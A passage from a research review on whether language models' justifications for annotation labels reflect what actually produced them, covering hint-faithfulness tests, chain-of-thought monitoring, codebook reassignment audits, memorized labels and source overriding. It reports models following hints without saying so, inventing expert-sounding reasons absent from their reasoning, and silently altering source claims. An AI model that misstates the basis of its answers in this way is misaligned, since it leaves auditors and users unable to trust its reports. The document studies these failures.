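The comparison has a serious limitation for annotation, though, because the prompts told the models to select one answer and didn't ask them to explain it. Many answers were just a letter, including 447 of the 452 that GPT-OSS-120B gave after following the hint about the grader. Its rate of 0.0% therefore doesn't show that it would omit the hint from a justification if a researcher asked for one. A better comparison would use only answers that give reasons.

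The keywords are also unreliable. The list for the claim about an earlier answer includes "consistent", so a model that writes "this is consistent with the equation" would count as acknowledging that hint. The lists for other hints include "source", "evaluation" and "pattern". The reasoning typically runs to thousands of tokens, so it has many more chances of an accidental match than a one-letter answer. Young calls keyword matching conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also overcount, mostly in the reasoning. The gap between the reasoning and the answer is too large for accidental matches to explain all of it, especially with keywords as specific as "unauthorized", but the exact percentages aren't very informative.

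Young also read more than 60 responses, some of which did contain justifications. In one case, the hint led DeepSeek-R1 to the false answer that diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral deposits on their catheters. The model had written in its reasoning that high blood sugar supports a different option, but its answer said that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form deposits. This explanation appeared nowhere in the reasoning. Such a justification should worry an auditor most, because it is specific and sounds expert. Young doesn't report how common such cases are.

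Other DeepSeek-R1 responses were more open. One answer acknowledged that the professor's view overrode an inconsistency the model had detected. The model still followed the professor on 328 of the 498 questions.

Disclosure depended on the hint. When the models followed the professor, a keyword appeared in both the reasoning and the visible text 58.8% of the time. When they followed their own supposed earlier answer, it appeared only in the reasoning 72.2% of the time, although the word "consistent" may have inflated that figure. A similar situation arises in annotation when a model checks its own label from an earlier pass. If the pattern holds there, the second justification could read like a fresh look at the post even when the model has mainly repeated its earlier label.

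### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The rates also depend on who or what decides whether a text acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 responses, leaving out those where the hint was only a change of order:

- **Patterns:** 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", which gave an overall rate of 74.4%.
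- **Patterns and panel:** the same patterns, followed by a vote of three language models on the responses that matched none, which gave 82.6%.
- **Claude Sonnet 4:** a language model that judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, which gave 69.7%.

The figure for the patterns alone is uncertain, because the rates reported for the separate hints imply about 82%. The other two methods clearly differ. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint in 98.9% of cases according to the patterns and panel, the highest rate of the 12 models, but in only 68.3% according to Claude Sonnet 4, the seventh highest. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth by the patterns and panel and third by Claude Sonnet 4.

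The methods disagreed most on cases in which a professor had suggested an answer. The patterns and panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, barely above chance. In a typical disagreement, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then says it has carefully analyzed the chemistry and also arrives at B. The patterns count this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't because the text presents the professor's view as incidental.

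Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better for an audit, because in all of these cases the model had given a different answer without the hint. If the hint caused the switch, a model that claims to have reached B through its own analysis has misdescribed the basis of its answer, even though it mentions the professor. The 99.3% for Qwen3.5-27B in the table above includes mentions of this kind, so it is compatible with the 68.3%.

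The stricter reading also has a weakness, because some of the switches were probably random. Moving the wrong answer to the top of the list produced only 186 switches in 5,976 attempts. If about that many would occur with any hint, they would make up 9% of the 2,034 switches to the professor's answer, but 29% of the 650 switches to the model's supposed earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in only 35.5% of these 650 switches, perhaps partly because there was often no influence to acknowledge.

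These differences make it hard to compare studies. Chen and colleagues report 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young's methods give 74.8% and 94.8%. The grading method is only one possible cause of the gap, because Young's hints were more explicit and the model version may have changed. A team that runs its own cue test should decide beforehand how to count a justification such as "The context line names the senator. The wording is sarcastic," which mentions the name without giving it as a reason. Reporting mentions and stated reasons separately would avoid the confusion.

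Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that failing to mention a hint shouldn't count as unfaithful, because that standard assumes a model's computation can be neatly expressed as a step-by-step narrative. This objection, like Parcalabescu and Frank's, matters less to an auditor, who asks only what the label was based on.

### METR's defence of the reasoning

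METR argues that a chain of thought can be highly informative even though readers shouldn't take it at face value. It treats the reasoning as a scratchpad rather than a report. If a model can't do something without writing down intermediate steps, those steps have to appear somewhere in the text, whether or not the text openly states what the model is doing.

To test this, the researchers used difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are almost impossible to guess. They kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then gave the model a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer directly, while others required a calculation or solving a riddle. The researchers also measured how much probability the model gave to the clue's answer when it had to respond immediately. They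 classed a clue as trivial if this probability was at least 99%, and as requiring reasoning if it was 1% or less.

Of 21,272 responses to clues that required reasoning, only three plausibly neither showed the main steps of working out the clue nor mentioned using it. This standard is lenient, since a model passes if it shows the steps but misrepresents where they came from. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clues were complex.

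In another test, OpenAI's o3 was asked to detect whether a model had used a clue. It was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the prompt that might have contained the clue. It detected 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of the rest as not using one. When the clues were trivial, it still detected about 99% of the responses that used them, even though the models often didn't acknowledge the clues.

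### Whether the defence applies to coding short texts

METR's main argument doesn't cover most simple annotation. METR says that the reasoning may reveal nothing about simple behaviors, such as taking protected characteristics into account when reviewing a résumé. A senator's name could affect a label in the same way, without any intermediate steps. The three hints that METR copied from Anthropic's tests, including the professor's opinion, were trivial for every model METR tested. Cox and colleagues' results on social acceptability also suggest that such short judgments don't need a scratchpad.

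The detector's success with trivial clues looks more promising, but it probably depends on the task. When a model takes the answer to a very hard problem from a clue, its reasoning lacks a proper derivation, and a reader who knows the problem can notice the gap. The reasoning has no such gap when the model labels the senator post hostile because of the name, since it can cite the sarcasm instead. METR's prompts also pressed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

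More recent models show the same difference between simple and complex hints. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on questions they could usually answer. With simple hints, every model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint more often than it gave that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, it was at most 5 points. However, if Dhoot graded a provider summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, some mentions of the hints could have been left out of the summary.

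Another of Dhoot's experiments gives more favorable evidence about the reasoning. Its hints were puzzles, some of which a model could solve without writing anything down. When models followed these hints, they failed to mention them less than 30% of the time, even when they didn't need the written steps. So models often mention an influence in their reasoning even when they could leave it out. But a puzzle is unusual in a prompt, so a model is more likely to comment on it than on a senator's name in a context line.

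METR's argument should apply better to complicated codebooks. Suppose a rule counts a news report as political violence only if it meets three of five criteria and no exception applies. If the model can't label such reports correctly without reasoning, its raw reasoning will probably show which criteria it checked. Even then, the name of a political party could influence the model's judgment on one criterion in a single step that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

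### Asking for the label only

A team might tell a model to return only the label in order to avoid reasoning altogether. With a reasoning model, that instruction may shorten the answer without stopping the hidden reasoning. In one response Young describes, Step-3.5-Flash's reasoning on an anatomy question reached A as the correct answer, then mentioned that the supplied answer key gave C, and switched to C. The visible answer was just the letter.

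Many models have a setting that turns reasoning off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested how well it works on six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran the models with reasoning turned off (or set to "minimal", the lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash), and again with an added instruction to give the final answer without any reasoning. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the visible text before each answer contained an inference, such as a comparison or the application of a rule. It agreed with five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

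| Type of question | Inference visible, reasoning off | Inference visible, reasoning off and answer-only instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

Choosing a label from a fixed list resembles answering a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, so turning reasoning off and adding an answer-only instruction should stop most visible reasoning in annotation. Changing the question format can also reduce it. When Lei and colleagues turned a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers into yes-or-no questions, the share of Qwen3-32B's responses with visible inference fell from 87% to 37%, with reasoning off but no answer-only instruction. Asking separately whether a post is hostile, neutral or supportive might therefore produce less visible reasoning than offering all three labels at once, although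 the effect might not extend beyond mathematics.

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions was about 85% with or without the answer-only instruction, but on open-ended questions the instruction reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points in the models whose reasoning could be turned off completely.

Lei and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside the model. Even when the model outputs only "hostile", it computes that label from the post and the prompt, and the senator's name can still affect it. If the provider hides the reasoning, the visible output can't show whether the model wrote any. If the provider reports the number of reasoning tokens for each response, the team can at least check that it is zero.

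## Whether labels follow the codebook that justifications cite

A justification is typically a claim that the text meets a definition in the codebook. For the senator post, it might read, "The post uses sarcasm to ridicule the senator, so it meets the definition of hostile." But "hostile" also has an ordinary meaning, and a model that had never been given the codebook might well choose the same label. When the definition and the ordinary meaning lead to the same label, neither the label nor the justification shows whether the model used the definition.

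### Reassigning the definitions

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations* separates the two by moving definitions from one label to another. A small version for the running example might look like this:

| Definition | Original label | Reassigned label |
|---|---|---|
| Insults or ridicules a politician (sarcasm counts as ridicule) | Hostile | Supportive |
| Mentions a politician without judging them | Neutral | Hostile |
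| Praises or defends a politician | Supportive | Neutral |

The senator post is sarcastic, so a model that follows the reassigned codebook should label it "supportive". If the model labels the post "hostile", it has kept the original label, which also matches the word's ordinary meaning. "Neutral" would fit neither codebook.

A codebook pairs each label *j* with a definition *d*ⱼ. The researchers choose a permutation π with π(*j*) ≠ *j* for every label and attach *d*ⱼ to label π(*j*), keeping the definition's wording, clarifications and examples. If human coders put a text in category *j*, the answer π(*j*) fits the reassigned definitions and the answer *j* fits the original ones.

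The researchers applied this audit to three datasets that Halterman and Keith (2024) assembled for *Codebook LLMs*: news reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party platforms. Mistral-7B labeled 1,000 documents from each dataset under ten rearrangements.

| Dataset | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Gave no valid label |
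|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Political violence | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party platforms | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

The labels matched the reassigned definition about as often as guesses would. The researchers kept 8 labels for protest events, 12 for political violence and 49 for party platforms, so a random choice would match the reassigned definition about 12.5%, 8.3% and 2% of the time.

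The definitions did affect Mistral-7B's labels, though. With the original codebook, its weighted F1 score on political violence was about 0.55 (the average of each label's F1, weighted by how common the label is). Under the reassigned codebooks, it kept the original label only 21% of the time. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain such a drop. The reassigned definitions evidently disrupted many of its labels without leading it to the ones they called for. On protest events the drop was much smaller, from an F1 of about 0.64 to 56% of original labels kept, perhaps because names such as "rally" and "march" are fairly clear without definitions.

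The same study also tested Mistral-7B with either the label names alone or the full, unaltered codebook. Adding the definitions raised its score by 0.10 on political violence but made no reliable difference on protest events and party platforms. If the model had justified a "rally" label by citing the definition of a rally, it could often have chosen the same label without that definition.

### What training and examples add

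Researchers often try to improve automated coding by fine-tuning, or further training the model on texts that people have already coded. The audit's researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, which improved scores with the original codebook in all six combinations of model and dataset. But when they reassigned the definitions, the fine-tuned models kept the original label 4.63 to 29.44 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. The models followed the reassigned definitions less often on protest events and showed no reliable change in three other cases. The only increase was 1.96 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on party platforms. A team that saw the higher agreement with human coders could easily conclude that the model had learned the codebook, when it had mainly learned to reproduce the coders' labels.

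Adding labeled examples to the prompt had a similar effect. For each text the model had to label, the researchers chose the most similar texts in the training data as examples. On political violence, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.548 to 0.774, but a simple program that gave each text the most common label among the same examples achieved 93% of that gain. In one case, the model had to code a Welsh party's statement that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. Human coders had labeled it as market regulation, but Mistral-7B labeled it as support for economic growth, the label of the most similar example. The model may have copied that label, or it may have chosen it because of the word "economy".

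The researchers also swapped two labels in the examples but left the codebook definitions in the prompt correct. When they swapped "assassination" and "terrorism" in the political violence examples, Llama-3.3-70B switched 79% of the texts it had originally given either label to the other one. It switched only 20% when they swapped "protest" and "rally" in the protest event examples.

Chochlakis and colleagues found that larger models' labels depended little on the examples in the prompt. But they scrambled their examples at random, so the models had no consistent alternative to learn. Here, the examples consistently showed a different use of the labels and came from texts much like the one to be coded.

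The models adopted the new meanings when the examples agreed with the reassigned definitions. When every definition was reassigned but the examples kept their original labels, Mistral-7B scored at most 0.025 against the new codebook. After the researchers relabeled the examples to match, it scored between 0.485 and 0.704. So the model could call a protest something else, but a written definition alone rarely got it to do so.

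### Is the audit too artificial?

No researcher would define "supportive" as ridicule, so a model that still labels ridicule "hostile" might be treating the definition as a clerical error, as a human coder might. The audit shows which one a model follows when a definition and a label name conflict, but in a normal codebook the two agree, and both could contribute to the model's choice.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar swap, along with some less artificial tests, on a task where label names are less informative. A model reads a news report and codes what one political actor did to another, choosing from 15 labels. If an activist announces a hunger strike, the correct code is "threaten". If he carries it out, the code is "protest", and if he ends it after negotiations, the code is "yield". Definitions clearly helped with these distinctions.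 Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average macro-F1, a score that counts every label equally, rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with a more detailed codebook.

He and colleagues tested whether the models could work from the definitions without the label names by replacing those names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". In a separate test, they swapped the names among the definitions.

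| Prompt | Original names (accuracy) | Neutral names (weighted F1) | Swapped names (weighted F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Detailed codebook and step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| Examples without definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

The results with neutral label names are the best evidence here that models can apply written definitions. With the detailed codebook, models lost only part of their performance, and with step-by-step reasoning they lost hardly any. But scores collapsed when the names had conflicting meanings. In one example, a report said North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree. The swapped codebook called threats "aid", but the model still answered "threaten".

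The swap was an even less fair test of the models than the one in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations*. He and colleagues left some original names in the instructions and definitions, so the prompt contradicted itself. They acknowledge this, and that they didn't test human coders on the same changes.

The most natural test only reversed the order of the codebook entries. This changed 21.2% of the labels that the models gave with the detailed codebook, though accuracy was nearly the same in both orders (0.619 and 0.625). The models always chose the most probable next token, so random variation doesn't explain the changes. A justification that quotes a definition would fit equally well in either order, even though these labels depended on the order of the definitions.

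### Larger models and realistic changes

Model size is a more serious limitation, and Halterman and Keith's study can't settle the matter either, because its models had 7 to 12 billion parameters. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations* includes a smaller audit of Llama-3.3-70B, with 200 documents per dataset and a single rearrangement. The model followed the reassigned definition for 24.5% of protest events, 24.5% of political violence reports and none of the party platform sentences. It kept the original label for 57.0%, 45.0% and 49.5%, respectively.

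Llama-3.3-70B did better when the researchers swapped only two definitions, those of assassination and terrorism, and gave no examples. Its score on political violence fell from 0.704 against the original codebook to 0.562 against the swapped one, while Mistral-7B's fell from 0.548 to 0.245. About half the documents belonged to the two swapped categories, so Llama-3.3-70B probably followed the new definitions for many of them. A larger model may therefore follow a limited change in a codebook even if it doesn't follow a complete reshuffle.

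Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested larger models with changes that could plausibly occur in practice. They asked nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and two 70-billion-parameter Llamas, to detect toxic or hateful content in five datasets, each with its own definition of such content. They sometimes gave the models a definition from another dataset, such as one covering only attacks on protected groups or one covering any disruptive behavior in an online game.

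A narrow definition of hate speech made the models flag too few texts, by about 12 percentage points relative to the datasets' own labels, and the broad gaming definition made them flag too many, by about 13 points. This is good evidence that definitions affect the labels models give.

But the definitions had a limited effect on individual labels. Adding definitions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made when the prompt just named the task. It corrected 20.8% of the wrong labels in which a model had reported more than 90% confidence. The correction rate was lower for the larger model, at 30.4% for Llama-3.3-70B and 37.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The correct definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%, and one of the borrowed definitions raised it slightly more.

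The models' existing idea of toxicity seems to explain part of this. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to say in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the answer was to each dataset's definition. Models whose answers were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, so it didn't show when they had the wrong one.

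### Labels that come from memory

Codebooks often limit coders to what the text says. A model may have far more information about the people mentioned, and that information can be accurate. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested whether such information affects the labels.

They took the names of 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed over the previous year, and wrote short texts that gave those names to ordinary people. The models had to code the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. If the text didn't give enough information, the correct label was "cannot determine". Some texts contradicted what is known about the celebrity, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no relevant details and might say only that the person had joined a choir.

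The same texts also appeared with up to four other names: one with the celebrity's first name, one with the surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and one that was invented. If the label differed between the famous name and the invented one, the likely cause was the model's knowledge of the celebrity.

The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate test, they recognized between 92.7% and 98.8% of the celebrities. But when the text contradicted what they knew about a celebrity, none of them ever gave the remembered label under the standard instructions. The small models did much worse with reassigned definitions, but this result concerns facts about a person, and Wang and Song didn't change what any label meant. These studies didn't test whether current commercial models would follow a reassigned codebook.

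When the text did not give a person's occupation, age or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine", while GPT-5.6 Luna often answered from memory. Luna was 17.0 percentage points more likely to give the celebrity's real occupation with the famous names than with the invented ones, 14.9 points more likely to give the real age bracket and 6.8 points more likely to give the real country. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people who had received public attention throughout the year and 7.3 points for those who had received it in only one month. Names that shared only a first name or surname with a celebrity had no effect.

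Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied in this way, 354 were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would reveal almost no errors. The labels are still invalid as measurements of the text, and they could distort a comparison between well-known and unknown people because they occur only for well-known ones.

One text read, "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden." GPT-5.6 Luna coded her occupation as entertainment and explained that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer", but the text doesn't mention her occupation. A reviewer who knows the singer could easily accept this justification, because she is an entertainer and the wording sounds like a report of what the text says.

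All three models sometimes inferred gender from the name alone, including invented names, although the instructions didn't allow it. Gemini 3.8 Flash never used memory for the other labels, but a famous name affected its ratings when Wang and Song asked the models to rate an applicant's suitability for a leadership role from 1 to 10, based only on a note about hobbies. The famous name raised Gemini's average of 1.08 by 0.28 points. GPT-5.6 Luna's average rose by 0.22 points, but that effect wasn't statistically reliable in the data they had held back for confirmation.

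The wording of the instructions also affected the labels. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered label for a famous name than for an invented one when the text didn't provide the relevant information.

| Attribute | Standard instructions | Told to work fast | Told that inaccurate annotators will be removed | Promised a bonus for specific labels |
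|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

The warning about inaccurate annotators is the most troubling case because a team might add a similar one to make the coding more careful. The original warning doesn't define accuracy as agreement with the text, and a label that is true of the celebrity can look more accurate than "cannot determine".

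The texts were short and artificial, and each model answered each prompt only once. But the invented names produced no remembered labels for these three attributes, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. In the running example, the posts most at risk would be those with little content, such as "The senator spoke for an hour". If the model's training data often mocks this senator, the model might label the post as mocking.

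### Safeguards and what they cost

Wang and Song tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Luna and the other models. One reminds the model that the person may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure, and that labels should be based only on the text. This reduced the effects on occupation, age and country to zero. But it also made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about gender, and its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 77.7% on texts where pronouns made the gender clear.

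This reminder would be hard to use in much real coding, because the people in real texts are often the public figures themselves. For the senator post, the statement "They are not that figure" would be false. A team could instead tell the model to rely only on the post, but Wang and Song's standard instructions already included this, and GPT-5.6 Luna still used its memory.

Replacing every name with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]" also removed the effects, and it raised accuracy on gender to 100% for all three models on texts with pronouns. However, software has to find every name reliably, and the method doesn't work if the codebook requires the model to know who someone is. For the senator post, a placeholder would probably do no harm. Using two different placeholders can also distinguish two people in a text, which deleting the names can't do.

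The remaining safeguard is to run each text with and without the name and compare the labels, which doubles the number of requests. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the two labels differed on 12.5% of the items, and using the label from the masked version for those items raised accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. A team that only wants to find out whether names are affecting its labels could run the comparison on a sample.

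### Overriding the task, openly or silently

A model may also depart from a text because it disagrees with it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) study this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, where an output is faithful if it reproduces a source document's claims, even when they are wrong, or if it adds a clearly separate disclaimer. This report has so far instead used "faithful" for justifications that match the basis of the label.

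They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which was true or acceptable in one version and false or objectionable in the other. They then asked models to summarize the documents. Every model reported the objectionable claims less faithfully than the acceptable ones. The difference ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A further experiment was closer to annotation because the models had to choose one of three labels for how a claim relates to the document, so they couldn't hedge. The average difference for 19 open-weight models was 33.0 points on documents about health, science and social bias, and 0.8 points on political and moral questions without a settled answer. If a codebook asks whether a post claims that a vaccine is dangerous, a model might code what it believes about the vaccine instead of what the post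 says. Wang and Song's models never made this kind of mistake, but the texts they were given contradicted only harmless facts about a person.

Zahraei and colleagues also had the models reason before summarizing, and used another language model to classify the reasoning of three of them. When GPT-4o changed a claim, its reasoning mostly discussed only the structure or style of the document, not whether the claim was true. In 65.1% of its chains of thought, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it as written. DeepSeek-V3 overrode the source least, and 81.3% of its reasoning showed no override.

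When Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes that it won't repeat a claim because the claim is false, its summary is unfaithful to the document, but its reasoning may be a faithful account of why. GPT-4o's reasoning is a greater problem for an auditor because it doesn't mention that the content of the claim affected the summaries, though the paired documents show that it did. Other justifications leave out the influence of a name or a date in much the same way.

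Explicitly telling the models to stick to the source did not reliably help. The median improvement across fifteen models was 8.8 points, but five got worse. The instruction also forbade adding opinions, which stopped some models from using the disclaimers that had let them report a claim while openly disagreeing with it.

### From labels to justifications

Most of these experiments measured labels and didn't examine justifications at all.

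| Study | What the model had to write | What the researchers analyzed |
|---|---|---|
| *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations* | Label only | Labels |
| He and colleagues | Label, with reasoning first in one condition | Labels |
| Casanova and colleagues | Label and confidence | Labels and confidence |
| Wang and Song | Labels and a one-sentence justification | Labels, with one justification quoted |
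| Zahraei and colleagues | Summary or label, with reasoning in some conditions | Summaries, labels and some of the reasoning |

The 55.80% for protest events is therefore not the share of justifications that misstate the basis of a label. Mistral-7B wrote no justifications in that audit, and asking for them might have changed its labels. In a normal codebook, the definition and the label name may also each be enough to produce the label, and citing only the definition would then be incomplete but not false.

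The sentence about the senator post claims that the post uses sarcasm to ridicule the senator and that it was labeled "hostile" because it meets the codebook's definition. The audits cast doubt only on the second claim. The first may well be faithful, because a model could recognize the ridicule and choose "hostile" for its ordinary meaning. Citing the codebook's definition doesn't show that it produced the label if the model would have kept that label under a different definition. The citation has some support if the label changes with the definition, as many labels did in the experiments by Casanova and colleagues.

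A more direct test would ask for justifications under a reassigned codebook, where "hostile" is defined as covering posts that pass no judgment. Suppose the model still labels the senator post hostile and writes that it meets the definition. Anyone with the codebook could see that the citation is false. If the model wrote instead that it was ignoring the definition because "hostile" normally means something else, the justification would probably be faithful even though the label broke the rules.

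## Whether justifications predict the model's labels on other texts

A cue test can show that a justification leaves something out, but it does little to show that a justification is informative. Simulation tests address this by giving a reader a text, the model's label and its justification, and asking the reader to predict the label the model will give to a changed version of the text. If the justification states the basis of the label, the reader should predict more accurately with it than without it.

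For the senator post, the justification cites sarcasm. A reader who believes it would make the predictions in the middle column.

| Changed post | Prediction if sarcasm is the basis | Prediction if the senator's name is the basis |
|---|---|---|
| "The senator gave another speech today. It was about the budget." | Not hostile | Hostile |
| The original words, with another senator's name in the context line | Hostile | Not hostile for at least some names |
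| "Oh good, more wisdom from the senator. My evening is complete." | Hostile | Hostile |

Only the literal rewrite and the new name can show whether the justification is right, because both bases predict the same label for the new sarcastic post. The result of a simulation test therefore depends heavily on which changes the researchers choose.

### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into two measures. Let *C* be the set of changed texts for which a reader can infer a label from the justification. For each text *x* in *C*, let *h*(*x*) be the label the reader infers and *o*(*x*) the label the model actually gives. Simulation precision is the share of inferences that are correct:

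precision = (number of texts in *C* with *h*(*x*) = *o*(*x*)) / (number of texts in *C*).

Simulation generality measures how varied the texts in *C* are:

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two texts in *C*).

A justification needs to support predictions that are correct and that cover many different texts. "The author writes 'just what we needed' to mock the senator" supports predictions only about posts with that phrase, though those predictions might all be correct. "The author uses sarcasm, which counts as ridicule" supports predictions about many different posts, so it would be more useful if its predictions were correct as often.

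In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled the reader about GPT-4's second answer.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on a task in which the model picks the better of two replies to a post. On StrategyQA, where people made the inferences, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. On the reply task, where GPT-4 made the inferences, precision was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written after it.

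They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. For explanations of the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.01. Different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.39, so disagreement among the raters can't explain why plausibility and precision were unrelated. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that plausible explanations need not be faithful, and here the more plausible explanations didn't lead to better predictions.

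### Why predictions need a baseline

Precision alone can't show that a justification helped. If a team writes ten new versions of the senator post and the model labels eight of them hostile, a reader who ignores the justification and always predicts "hostile" will be right 80% of the time, about the average precision on StrategyQA. The relevant figure is the difference in precision between predictions made with and without the justification, when the reader sees the original text and its label both times.

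Chen and colleagues measured only predictions made with an explanation. To check that their measure could detect bad explanations, they had the model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But much of that drop may reflect readers expecting the opposite answer, so it doesn't show that the details of the normal explanations were informative.

### The positive case

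Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model read a short text, gave one of two labels and explained it, with the label and the explanation in random order. Most of the texts were profiles that the researchers had generated from tables of data. The seven datasets covered:

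- heart disease
- diabetes
- recurrence of breast cancer
- employees leaving their jobs
- income
- responses to a bank's marketing
- moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

For the first six, the changed text was another profile from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. For example, one patient might be older than the other and have a different type of chest pain. The researchers used existing profiles because changing features at will can produce combinations that no real person could have. For the dilemmas, they generated pairs of scenarios with the same kinds of people in different numbers. There were 7,000 pairs in total.

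Five other language models served as readers. Each predicted the label for the second text once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

The denominator is the largest possible improvement, so NSG is the share of that improvement the explanations produced. An NSG of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they misled. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, so NSG is 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%.

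Explanations increased accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. It rose steadily with size in the Qwen family, from 11.0% for the smallest model to 35.6% for the largest, but showed no clear trend among the commercial models.

Random variation in the labels explains only part of the remaining error. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated how well a reader would do by always predicting each text's most frequent label. For Qwen3-32B, this would give an NSG of 77.8%, more than twice the measured 35.6%, so most of the remaining error for that model involved labels it gave fairly consistently.

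This is good evidence that justifications can carry information about how a model labels texts. The setting is also closer to annotation than the exam questions in most studies of hints. But the features that matter in a profile are already separate and named. A justification can cite "low salary" because the profile states the salary, whereas a model labeling a post has to infer sarcasm from the text.

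Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on 2,013 pairs based on written questions about social stereotypes. In one question, a truck driver asks for fundraising advice and a professor makes mistakes in the paperwork, and the model has to answer who is incompetent. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. Because they tested only two models on one such dataset, it's unclear whether the lower gains come from the subject, the format or the language model that wrote the changed questions.

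### A model's own explanations and those of other models

An explanation could help a reader just by naming the features of a profile that usually matter for heart disease, even if it revealed nothing about the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same label. The table shows the results for the three strongest models in each family.

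| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the model's own explanations predicted its labels better than another model's explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude emphasized low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models then gave different labels to a second profile with a longer tenure and more education. All five readers predicted the new label correctly from the model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

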